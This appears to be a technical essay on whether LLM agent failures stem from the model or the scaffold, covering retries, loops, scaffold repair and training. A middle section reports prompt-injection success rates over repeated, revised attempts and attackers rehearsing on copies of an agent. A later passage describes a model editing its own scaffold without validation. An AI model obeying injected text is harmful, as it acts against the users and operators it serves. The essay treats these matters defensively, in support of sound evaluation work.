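A restart clears the conversation but not the order database or the files. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 100 chains of related bugs from Python projects. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked through 304 bugs in the same basic scaffold, with three ways of managing context.

| What the agent started with at each bug | Bugs fixed |
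|---|---|
| Correct human repairs of all earlier bugs | 58.9% |
| Its own earlier repairs, with a fresh conversation | 36.5% |
| Its own earlier repairs, with the old conversation | 36.9% |

The first bug in each chain was about equally hard in all three conditions. GPT-5.5 fixed 75.9% of third bugs when it started from the correct earlier repairs and 28.2% when it started from its own. For these newer models, inherited code mattered far more than inherited conversation. But a transcript contains useful information as well as mistakes, so the average effect of keeping it could be small because the benefit and the harm cancel out. GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points from keeping the transcript.

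In the basic configuration, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs (48%) became successes when the agent started from correct code. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 to earlier repairs, but some may be due to chance, since an agent that fails to fix a bug once can succeed on a rerun. The overall drop in success is less likely to be chance because it appeared in all 21 combinations of model and context method.

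Some inherited problems were not clearly the agent's mistake. When the researchers could trace a problem to one shared file, the earlier repair had usually done too little rather than too much. In one chain, the human repair changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test relied on the other changes, so the task may be partly at fault.

Making the history look clean can worsen such an error. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The model got 51% of the remaining items right with a neutral note and 66% with a truthful note giving the correct value. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The two edits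 also differ in ways other than truthfulness, such as who appears to be speaking, and most continuations ran out of steps. Even so, both edits put the correct value in the context, and only the truthful note improved accuracy.

A second experiment varied whether a database write had taken effect and whether the tool reported success. When the write had not taken effect, task success was 28% with a false success message and 45% with a truthful failure message. When the write had taken effect, task success was 38% with a false failure message and 49% with a truthful success message. The false failure message resembles a timeout on a refund that has already gone through.

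Retrying such a refund could pay the customer twice. An idempotency key can protect against this by letting the payment system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the scaffold leaves the choice of key to the model, the model still has to reuse the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly all 40 times. A different model or better wording would have fixed Luna's mistake, but tool code that attaches the key itself would remove the choice.

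Another option is to check the system's state before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting it tested.

### A successful query, repeated 254 times

A scaffold can also multiply successful calls. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a data agent at the software company Funnel, which randomly assigned new tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM repeated a successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, the model was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview.

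The agent's first error in this loop was treating the preview as something another query could extend, and an ambiguous tool description may have contributed. The scaffold multiplied the error because it didn't check for repeated calls. A limit on failed calls would not have stopped the loop, because every call succeeded. Some saved instructions also referred to tables and fields that didn't exist.

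Opus overcame most of these problems, so the model was also a cause. GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task, and Opus averaged 11. Each GLM call took 7.8 seconds, compared with 18.1 for Opus, but GLM took 14% longer to finish a task. Catovic recommends labelling previews clearly, detecting equivalent calls and limiting the total number of calls. He reports that GLM now works well, but gives no before-and-after figures to show which change helped.

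Such a loop costs more as it goes on. If each query adds $c$ tokens and the scaffold resends the whole history every time, $n$ queries send about

$$c \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With $c = 1{,}000$, eleven queries send 66,000 tokens and 254 send about 32 million. Compaction and caching reduce the bill, but the agent still makes no progress. A search of 6,549 agent projects in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found 68 loops without an adequate limit, including retries and model-controlled continuation.

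### Measuring the first error and the multiplier

To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, a firm testing a shop's payment agent can first switch off all retries and automatic continuation. Suppose it runs 1,000 test tickets against a copy of the payment system, and the agent makes 20 wrong payments, each on a different ticket. With the normal settings, the agent makes 90 wrong payments on 60 tickets.

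About 20 of the 90 wrong payments are first-attempt errors. Retries and automatic continuation led to wrong payments on roughly 40 more tickets, and the other 30 are repeat payments on tickets that had already gone wrong. If a better model halved the first-attempt errors but the multiplier stayed at 4.5, the agent would still make about 45 wrong payments.

The firm can then change one setting at a time:

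| Change | What fewer wrong payments would suggest |
|---|---|
| Lower the retry limit | The agent has too many chances |
| Replace earlier attempts in the context with a short description | The old attempts mislead the model |
| Restore the database before each attempt | Earlier actions cause later errors |
| Block a repeated request unless something has changed | The agent repeats itself without learning anything |
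| Make the refund tool attach an idempotency key | Payments go out again after timeouts |

Context clearing needs more than one version because Gumaan's small models repeated calls and Llama stopped prematurely. The firm should also count correctly completed tickets, because setting the retry limit to zero may prevent 70 wrong payments but leave hundreds of legitimate refunds unpaid.

### How often retries rescue a run

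*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) collects results for three coding agents on real software bugs. An agent gets credit if any of its attempts succeeds.

| Agent | First attempt | Within several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 76.1% | 81.2% (three) | 98.6% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% (five) | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% (five) | 79.0% |

The extra attempts solved between 21% and 24% of the tasks that failed at first. To benefit from this, a deployed agent also has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

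Yang attributes Verdent's shortfall to failed attempts left in the context, and concludes that clearing it before a retry always helps. The model's close fit is weak evidence for this, because its one free parameter was fitted to a single number, the three-attempt score. USEagent and OpenHands started afresh each time, yet fell even further short of the score that independent attempts would produce. Yang attributes their results to differences in task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's.

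Retries help most when something temporary went wrong. *ChromaFlow* (2026) points out that if the cause will persist, such as a missing file, retries just waste time and budget. The way a scaffold reports an error also affects recovery. Woo and colleagues added a user turn that explained the failure and the appropriate response, which raised success on explicit tool errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. They found no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which included silent data corruption.

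Automatic continuation may rescue some runs too, though when Liu and Han added it to OpenCode, it did little better than simply trying again.

### Attacks with one attempt and with many

An attacker who can send the shop fifty forged notes has fifty chances. This table compares success rates for prompt injection on one attempt and on many with what independence would predict:

| Target | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction if independent |
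|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, browsing | 2.05% | 30.7% (up to 64) | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, browsing | 0.49% | 65.2% (up to 64) | 27% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model without extra safeguards. The browsing results come from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), in which the attacker revised the injection after each failure.

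Rates below the prediction suggest that some attacks, or attacks in some situations, almost never work, however often someone tries. GPT-5.5's rate is far above the prediction, probably because the attacker's revisions made later attempts more effective. GPT-5.5 looks safer than Sonnet 5 after one attempt but much less safe after 64. The attacks that change data matter most for a refund agent, and their success rates after many attempts were lower, at 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5.

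A high success rate on a single attempt is evidence that this model, in this scaffold, handles planted text badly. When an attack succeeds only after many attempts, the result also depends on how often the attacker can try and what feedback they get, which the integrator partly controls. The firm could suspend an account after several forged notes, or stop its replies from revealing why a refund failed. The scaffold's own retries also raise the risk. If it gives the model five independent chances to act on one note, a 2% risk per attempt becomes nearly 10%.

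Limits on live attempts help less if the attacker can rehearse on a separate copy of the agent and send the shop only the attack that worked. A high success rate over many attempts would then be stronger evidence that the model or the tool's approval check needs fixing. The rate also depends on the environment. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, and that safeguards cut the rate of success within 200 attempts to 57.1% in the graphical interface.

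Defences that eventually fail equally often can differ in how many attempts it takes to break them. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to attack an email assistant, successful teams averaged 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The number varied widely between teams, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded.

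Some developers publish enough to make this comparison. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score against known attacks. An integrator can't work out the risk from a persistent attacker by putting that score into the independence formula. In the browsing test, the formula would have underestimated GPT-5.5's many-attempt rate by more than half.

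## Testing a diagnosis by the repair it recommends

Suppose an engineer thinks the shop's agent pays forgers because compaction drops the fact that the customer wrote the approval note. The team can test this by changing the summary to keep the source of each claim. If the engineer is right, wrong payments should fall, but only on tickets long enough to trigger compaction.

As in an ablation, the team also needs a control of similar size, such as making the summary keep the delivery address. The team runs every version on tickets that nobody used to form the diagnosis, and on legitimate requests of the kind the agent already handles well. The results might look like this:

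| Version | Wrong payments on 200 new forged-note tickets | Correct refunds on 200 staff-approved tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 190 |
| Summary keeps the source of each claim | 3 | 189 |
| Summary keeps the delivery address (control) | 15 | 190 |

These results support the diagnosis. If the control had cut wrong payments to 4, longer summaries in general would better explain the improvement. If correct refunds had fallen to 120, the agent might just have been paying less often.

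It helps to write down the prediction before the test. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang and colleagues require the agent that edits a scaffold to record its acceptance conditions in advance, then check the logs to confirm that the edit took effect. An edit that never ran can't confirm a diagnosis, even if the score goes up.

Without such checks, a wrong diagnosis can get worse with each repair. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Luna editing its own scaffold with no validation between edits. Luna added compaction that deleted information it needed, so its runs got longer. It attributed the long runs to useless repeated attempts and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. Its average score fell by 9.23 points overall.

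### Gains that come from something else

A team that tries many repairs and keeps the best will overestimate it, because the winner probably had some luck. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, bound the expected overestimate from measurement noise by

$$s\sqrt{2 \ln K},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise in each score. On their planning benchmark, one run has a noise of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, so choosing the best of 20 candidates could add up to 0.056 on average. Scoring each candidate over four runs halves this. Fresh runs of the winner remove this bias, but only new tasks can show whether the repair works beyond the ones used to choose it.

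A gain may be real but have a different cause than the team thought. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) audits a search that had found a "rescue" for a small model. When the model used up its token budget reasoning, the scaffold called it again with reasoning off. The gain held up on new questions. But the starting configuration produced no readable answer to any of the 556 questions in a corrected re-evaluation, and simply leaving reasoning off worked about as well and used less than half the tokens. A bug had also sent the model the correct answer to every question. Repeating the experiment couldn't reveal the bug because it affected every call.

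Comparing results with a simple baseline exposes other false repairs. With a larger model, two scaffolds found by search gained 34 points over the benchmark's normal setting and reached accuracies of 0.540 and 0.545, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.539.

### Rescuing a run with one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark that tests models' diagnoses of agent failures by carrying out the repairs they recommend. Its 62 test cases are repeatable failures by small models working in the simulated back office of an online retailer, and they average 66 steps each. The diagnosing model reads the whole failed run and names one step $t$ and a replacement action $a'$. The system restores the state before that step, executes $a'$ and lets the original agent continue.

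The control, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo, replays the agent's own action $a_t$ at the same step. If $S(t, a)$ is the percentage of five continuations that succeed after action $a$ at step $t$, the score in percentage points is

$$S(t, a') - S(t, a_t).$$

The subtraction matters because replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time.

Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 scored highest at 51.3 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest at 32.3, but no difference between any two models was significant after correction. Haiku scored 47.4 when it could reason for longer. Agreement with other models predicted repair success poorly. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth at repairing runs.

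In one case, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one with the original email. Two others went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order, which worked in three of five continuations, compared with none in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five continuations with the original refund.

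An intervention can work even when it comes long after the original mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could prevent the wrong payment, and so could entering the right amount at step 40. In the lamp case, a correct action at the refund call would also have stopped the payment, though the underlying fault might be a system prompt that omits where staff record approvals.

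A successful rescue therefore shows a point where the run could still be saved, but not whether to change the model or the scaffold. Every replacement in ReplayRCA is a model action, and the diagnosing model is told that the run failed. The shop can't insert the right action into future tickets by hand, so it still needs a change that makes the agent choose that action or blocks the wrong one.

### From failed runs to scaffold patches

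Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, built HarnessFix to produce such changes. It uses language models for each stage:

1. Break each failed run into steps, and link each step to the earlier information it used and the rule that triggered it.
2. Match those links to specific places in the scaffold, such as a line of a prompt or a function.
3. Work back from the failure to the responsible steps, and merge diagnoses that recur across runs.
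4. Write a patch, using a fixed list of repair types and editing only permitted files.
5. Accept the patch if it reduces the fault on separate validation tasks without breaking too many tasks that the original scaffold solved.

In an example from AppWorld, the model requests a payment but leaves out the recipient's email address. The payment service rejects the request, but the scaffold hides the error, records a success and lets the agent declare the task complete. The repair shows the model the error and blocks completion until the payment request exists. The model is still just as likely to leave out the address, but it can now detect the mistake and try again.

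The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks completed with GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs. Meta-Harness is a competing system that searches for better scaffold code using scores and transcripts.

| Benchmark | Original scaffold | HarnessFix without its diagnosis stage | Meta-Harness | Full HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 43.3 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 45.3 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
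| AppWorld (everyday applications) | 36.7 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 17.6 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 26.5 |

HarnessFix also beat the best human-designed scaffold on each benchmark, by 1.9 to 8.6 points. Meta-Harness used 64% to 101% more tokens than HarnessFix to find its repairs. The test sets are small, though, and the gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is about three tasks out of 34.

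The most useful control is the column without diagnosis, where patches based on rough summaries of the runs still gained 7.8 points on GAIA, compared with 18.4 for the full system. A better score is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis was right. The diagnosis stage added another 10.6 points on GAIA and 4.9 to 6.6 points elsewhere.

HarnessFix can't rule out the scaffold as the cause of a failure, because its diagnoses always name some part of the scaffold. Its 85% agreement with human labels on the responsible step doesn't test whether the scaffold was at fault either, because people labelled only failures already classed as scaffold failures.

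### Repairs that make up for a weaker model

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, tried to compensate for the model's weaknesses by changing the scaffold. They used three small models on seven routine business tasks, such as approving equipment budgets and auditing attendance records. For each combination of model and task, Gemini 3.1 Pro read failed runs and rewrote the scaffold, with a budget of $20 per search. They then ran the best scaffold from three searches on a held-out test.

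The new scaffolds significantly improved 16 of the 21 pairings, and seven of them matched Gemini 3.1 Pro in a generic scaffold. On budget approval, Gemma 4 26B rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, against 97.3% for Gemini. The repair gave Gemma a step-by-step plan, removed tools it didn't need and blocked it from sending the same message twice. Across all seven tasks, Gemma's average rose from 31.4% to 80.2%, at about 4% of Gemini's cost per task.

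A successful scaffold repair does not show that the model was sound. In the same generic scaffold, Gemini did far better than Gemma on most of the tasks, so a better model would also have prevented many of the failures. The repair moved work that Gemma did badly into instructions and code.

Repairing the scaffold does not fix every weakness. Ministral 3 8B, the weakest of the three models, stayed at 0% on stock alerts and anomaly detection after the search. Repairs also worked better on repetitive tasks. In a controlled comparison, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 68.0% as the workflows became more varied. Yang and colleagues did not optimise a scaffold for Gemini, so the gap between the models could be wider in a fair comparison than these results suggest.

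The shop's approval check is an extreme case because it stops the payment whether the model misread the note, trusted a bad summary or followed a badly worded prompt. It is a good repair but a poor test of any of those diagnoses, since it would work whichever one was correct.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights

The same problem arises when training fixes a failure. Tian and colleagues improved a scaffold for travel planning, then trained each of two small models on its own best runs in the improved scaffold. They tested each version of the model in each version of the scaffold on 72 held-out tasks. The table shows results for the better of two training variants for each model.

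| Model and scaffold | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original scaffold | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Original model, improved scaffold | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Trained model, original scaffold | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Trained model, improved scaffold | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Changing the scaffold and training the model each helped about equally on their own, so someone who tried only one repair could have blamed whichever part they changed. As a control, Tian and colleagues trained a model on runs with shuffled answers. This model did worse than the original model, so the useful content of the runs mattered, not just the extra training.

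They recommend changing the scaffold to fix failures of process, such as loops and exhausted step limits, and training the model to fix plans that are complete but poor. The division is rough, because training the 4B model also reduced its loops, and a run that both loops and plans badly counts as a loop. The limit of training was clearer on a web-browsing benchmark, where the scaffold's gain came from showing the model two pages of history instead of one. Training did not add to that gain, and it cannot give the model the contents of a page it never received.

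*Co-Harness* changes both parts but doesn't really choose between them. Each round starts with the scaffold, where the system skips failures labelled "agent_error" and accepts a patch only if

$$\delta_{\text{in}} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_{\text{out}} \ge 0,$$

where $\delta_{\text{in}}$ is the change in score on examples of the targeted failure and $\delta_{\text{out}}$ the change on earlier successes and unrelated tasks. It then trains the model on good runs from the patched scaffold, whatever the labels were. The training doesn't target the "agent_error" failures, so its success can't confirm that the model caused them.

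In *Co-Harness*, two Qwen3 models averaged 58.5% on three mathematics competitions after the first scaffold repairs and 78.9% after two rounds of repair and training. The paper includes no comparison with models trained without scaffold repairs, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from repair and how much from training.

### Choosing where to make the repair

| | Scaffold repair | Model training |
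|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often hours or days | Usually longer, and needs access to the weights |
| Reach | Products that share the scaffold | Every product that uses the trained model |
| When the model is replaced | Stays in place but may help less | Lost unless the new model learns the same behaviour |
| Side effects | Longer contexts, conflicting instructions, blocked legitimate actions | Possible changes on unrelated tasks |
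| Hard limits | Code can refuse an action every time | Makes a bad proposal less likely |

Scaffold repairs partly transfer to other models. Chen and colleagues ran four other models in the GAIA scaffold they had repaired for GPT-5 mini. These models gained 5.5 to 9.5 points, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 when HarnessFix repaired the scaffold for each model separately. Yang and colleagues advise repeating the search for each new small model.

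Training a model for one scaffold can make the two depend on each other. In *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold and model that had developed together succeeded on 77.2% of API tasks, but pairing either one with earlier versions of the other gave averages of 71% to 72%. Scaffold repair can still help after training. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports that scaffold edits raised an already fine-tuned agent's score from 59.2% to 64.2%.

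Even a few lines of text can have large side effects. During a long automatic run of *Co-Harness*, a prompt with extra mathematical advice cut accuracy by about 16.5 points because it conflicted with the model's usual way of reasoning. The system then removed it.

### Which repairs become obsolete

Many scaffold repairs may be temporary. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that scaffold parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions and retrieval tricks, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. The developers of the agent Pharos removed several such parts that an earlier agent, Danus, had used. A firm that keeps adding instructions to prevent old mistakes may end up with a long prompt that distracts a model that no longer makes those mistakes.

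The usual reply is that permissions and validation serve a different purpose from workarounds. The refund tool's approval check enforces the shop's decision about who may authorise a payment, and improving the model doesn't give it that authority. Checking that a payment went through also remains useful, since payment services will still fail sometimes. But a check written around one model's habits, such as a parser that corrects that model's usual formatting mistakes, can become obsolete like any other workaround.

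When the firm changes models, it can delete an old instruction if the new model does as well without it, but removing the approval check calls for more caution. Tian and colleagues found that rules enforcing compliance mostly made no measurable difference to planning scores, though those scores don't account for the harm a rare forbidden action could do. Even if the new model makes no wrong payments on 200 forged-note tickets with the check switched off, its true rate of wrong payments on such tickets could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

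## When the question has no single answer

A team can test every repair carefully and still be unable to attribute a failure to the model or the scaffold. Usually this is because some evidence is missing. But sometimes there would be several equally good answers even if the team knew the failure rate of every configuration and could replay every run exactly. The question is then ill-posed, meaning it leaves out something the answer depends on.

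If someone can name a further measurement that would settle whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure, the answer is merely unknown, even if nobody can make that measurement any more. The question is ill-posed if two engineers agree on every measurement and still disagree about the answer.

### Failures that nobody can reproduce

Suppose the shop's agent pays a forger on Tuesday, then handles the same ticket correctly in 20 reruns. The agent may make this mistake only rarely, or a timeout in Tuesday's order lookup may have caused it. The question of what caused the failure is still valid, but the cause is unknown because the team didn't save the context and tool results, which would have helped it choose between these explanations.

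Liu and Han found in their reruns that failures that disappear like this are common. The agents still edited much the same files, with an overlap of 0.80 between reruns, where 1 means identical sets. A different outcome therefore doesn't imply that the agent took a visibly different approach.

If the team didn't save the evidence needed to attribute a failure, the accurate verdict is "cause not established", with a note of what is missing. Dividing the blame equally between the model and the scaffold would be a finding that the evidence doesn't support.

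### When the ranking changes with the comparison

When two bricklayers build a wall together, counting the bricks each one laid shows how much each contributed. That doesn't work when one worker lays every brick and the other only prepares the mortar, because comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick wouldn't show who did more. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, by the geneticist Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974), uses this example to criticize dividing a trait between genes and environment. A model and a scaffold also work together on every ticket.

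The philosopher Elliott Sober draws a related contrast in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). If gravity and an electric force act on a particle, a physicist can divide the acceleration between them because the two contributions add up. There is no comparable way to divide a plant's height between its genes and its fertiliser.

Variance shares divide the differences between cases instead, but Lewontin objects that they depend on which cases happen to be in the population. Suppose these are the wrong payments per 100 forged-note tickets, for two models and two ways of summarising a long conversation:

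| | Summary keeps the source of each claim | Summary drops the source |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 14 |
| Model B | 8 | 8 |

If half the shops use summaries that keep the source and half use summaries that drop it, both models average 8 and the choice of model seems not to matter. If 90% keep the source, model A averages 3.2 and looks much safer than B. If 90% drop it, A averages 12.8 and looks more dangerous. The four failure rates are the same in all three cases, so more testing would not show which model is safer in general.

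Lewontin also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. With equal numbers of all four configurations, the variance in the table is 18. If every shop switched to model A, no differences between models would remain, but the variance would rise to 36 because A is the model that depends on the summary.

A variance share also doesn't predict what a repair will do. Lewontin points out that a trait can be entirely heritable in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Similarly, if no shop's refund tool checked for staff approval, the missing check would explain none of the differences between shops, but adding it could still stop the wrong payments.

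He allows one exception. If the difference between two models is the same in every scaffold, the effects of model and scaffold add up and the mix of configurations doesn't matter. But he warns that a small interaction over a narrow range of conditions is weak evidence that the interaction is small over a wider range.

Not everyone accepts the whole critique. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that it makes no sense to give either genes or environment more credit in a single case, though one may well be responsible for more variation in a population. He thinks analysis of variance is a poor way to measure that, and he proposes an alternative. The philosopher Neven Sesardic opposes Lewontin more directly. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that Lewontin and Sesardic have different concepts of genetic causation and different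 purposes, as one would expect if the question is underspecified.

A firm can check whether the answer depends on the configuration by repeating each model or scaffold swap, with reruns, from every configuration it cares about. There is no general ranking if the model matters more in one configuration and the scaffold in another, or if a change helps in one and hurts in another. Liu and Han saw a possible case when they turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers. Its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Eleven points is only about five of the 45 tasks, so this reversal needs more runs before anyone relies on it.

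Even when the model and scaffold interact strongly, claims about a specific configuration are still true or false. In the table, replacing model A with model B prevents 6 wrong payments per 100 tickets when the summary drops the source, and causes 6 when the summary keeps it. A firm can also look for changes that help in some configurations and hurt in none, such as keeping the source in the summary.

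### Two faults that each suffice

Now suppose a bug in the scaffold marks every order "exception approved", and the model also accepts forged notes. Replacing the model doesn't stop the refund, because even a careful model would rely on the order record. Fixing the bug doesn't stop it either, because the current model would still accept the customer's forged note. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, and by the but-for test neither fault caused it.

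This is the reverse of the original lamp case, where a better model or an approval check would each have been enough:

| What the team repairs | Failure that needs both faults | Failure for which either fault suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wrong payment | Wrong payment |
| The model only | No wrong payment | Wrong payment |
| The scaffold only | No wrong payment | Wrong payment |
| Both | No wrong payment | No wrong payment |

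Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove a version of this for an agent's memory. Let $v(S)$ be the agent's expected score when its context contains the memories in $S$. Two harmful memories $i$ and $j$ are redundant if

$$v(S) = u(S \setminus \{i, j\}) - \Delta \cdot \mathbb{I}[\,i \in S \text{ or } j \in S\,],$$

where $u$ is the score without either of them and $\Delta > 0$ is the harm that one or both do. When both are present, deleting $i$ leaves $j$ in place, so the score stays the same, and vice versa. The measured effect of each deletion is zero. The Shapley value of each memory is $-\Delta/2$, because in a random order each has an even chance of coming first and bringing in the whole penalty.

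Testing deletions one at a time often fails when harmful memories are redundant. Yang and colleagues planted false memories in long conversations and had Kimi-K2.6 answer questions about them. When a case contained a single directly conflicting memory, testing deletions one at a time restored the right answer 87.2% of the time. In the 285 cases with two redundant memories, it found 12.3% of the harmful memories and restored 6.3% of the answers. *MeClear*, which estimates Shapley values and then checks that deleting the suspected memories corrects the answer, restored 68.4%.

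A team can detect overdetermination by making the repairs together as well as separately. Ten suspected faults form 45 pairs, so the team will usually start with pairs that could produce the same error, such as two places that store an approval.

The record of the run sometimes shows which fault caused the failure. If the buggy scaffold had issued the refund before the model read the customer's message, the bug alone would have caused the refund. The question has no single answer only when both faults affect the same decision and neither takes effect first. Even then, the team can report that either fault alone would have been enough to cause the failure, and that it has to fix both.

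### No model without a scaffold

A team can run an agent without a particular memory, but a model always needs some scaffold, if only a program that sends it text and does something with the reply. The team therefore has no neutral baseline for measuring what the scaffold adds.

Some papers report results for a model "alone". *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) does this for question answering, where one reply is the whole task. It reports an accuracy of 0.488 for GPT-5.4-mini with a direct call, and an average gain of 0.275 from scaffolds that other models built. A direct call is a sensible baseline for such questions, though it still includes a prompt and code to extract the answer.

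The baseline is harder to interpret when the agent has to act. In *HarnessNet* (2026), three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters failed most of the simulated household tasks in a "model-only" setting. All three reached similar scores in a scaffold that researchers had developed with one of them. If the model-only setting is the baseline, that scaffold deserves most of the credit. But a scaffold that greatly improves on a minimal setup can add very little compared with a competing scaffold. Liu and Han found that average scores across four models differed by just 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on their larger task set.

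Using the bare model as the baseline can be misleading when attributing failures. Without a refund tool, the model can't pay anyone, so no wrong payment would have happened without the scaffold. This would be true even if the scaffold were perfect and the model were terrible.

A firm can check whether an attribution depends on the baseline by trying two or three replacements it might actually use, such as last month's scaffold and a competitor's. If the scaffold appears to cause the failures when compared with one replacement but not with another, no general statement about "the scaffold's contribution" will be right. A claim that names the baseline, such as "Our scaffold lets through 7 more wrong payments per 100 tickets than last month's did," is still sound.

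### Training inside one scaffold

Developers often train a model on runs from one scaffold, and the model learns that scaffold's conventions along with the task. This makes the question "would another scaffold have done better?" ambiguous. It could mean using the model as it is in the other scaffold, or first training it on runs from that scaffold.

The same scaffold change can hurt or help performance, depending on whether the model is trained further in the new scaffold. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to operate simple web pages. One alternative scaffold let it make two clicks in a single decision. The trained model did worse when they moved it to that scaffold without further training. After further training there, it did better than both the original model in the original scaffold and a copy that had received the same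 amount of extra training in the original scaffold.

They explain this by splitting an agent's return, a score that rewards success and penalises departures from a reference model's behaviour:

$$J(m, s) = C(s) - M(m, s).$$

The ceiling $C(s)$ is the best return any model could achieve in scaffold $s$. The mismatch $M(m, s)$ is the return model $m$ loses by not making the best decisions in that scaffold. Training changes only the mismatch, but a new scaffold can change both terms. Comparing scaffolds with one fixed model therefore doesn't separate how good each scaffold is from how well the model has learned to use it.

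Nine scaffold changes made a trained model worse at first but left room for a gain. Seven of them raised the performance ceiling, and after retraining, each of those seven produced an agent that beat the original. The other two lowered the ceiling and brought no gain.

A change of layout alone can make a trained model fail. Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in a model's observations without changing the contents or the correct actions. The model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Presenting the menu of actions as a list had almost no effect on the success rate, which was 86.0%.

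Who is at fault for the lost 66 points? The ceiling did not move, so the new layout is no worse than the old one, and a model trained on it could do just as well. But the present model worked until someone changed the layout. Mu and colleagues computed both terms of the equation exactly, and neither answer is better supported than the other. (The model is tiny and had to pick actions from a menu of short codes, so larger models may be less fragile.)

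Larger models show the same dependence on coding tasks. Liu and Han mention losses of as much as 29 points when fine-tuned models change scaffold. The figure goes back to Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, who ran four fine-tuned models with about 30 billion parameters in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. For the model behind the 29 points, trained on runs from a scaffold called OpenHands, the results were:

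| | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.2% | 14.0% | −11.2 |
| After this training | 49.7% | 20.4% | −29.3 |
| Gain from training | +24.5 | +6.4 | |

The trained model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Within mini-SWE-agent, it still scored 6 points higher than it did before its training in OpenHands. Whether the training "caused" the poor mini-SWE-agent score depends on which comparison is used. The two columns may also differ in other ways, because the OpenHands scores were previously published, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent themselves.

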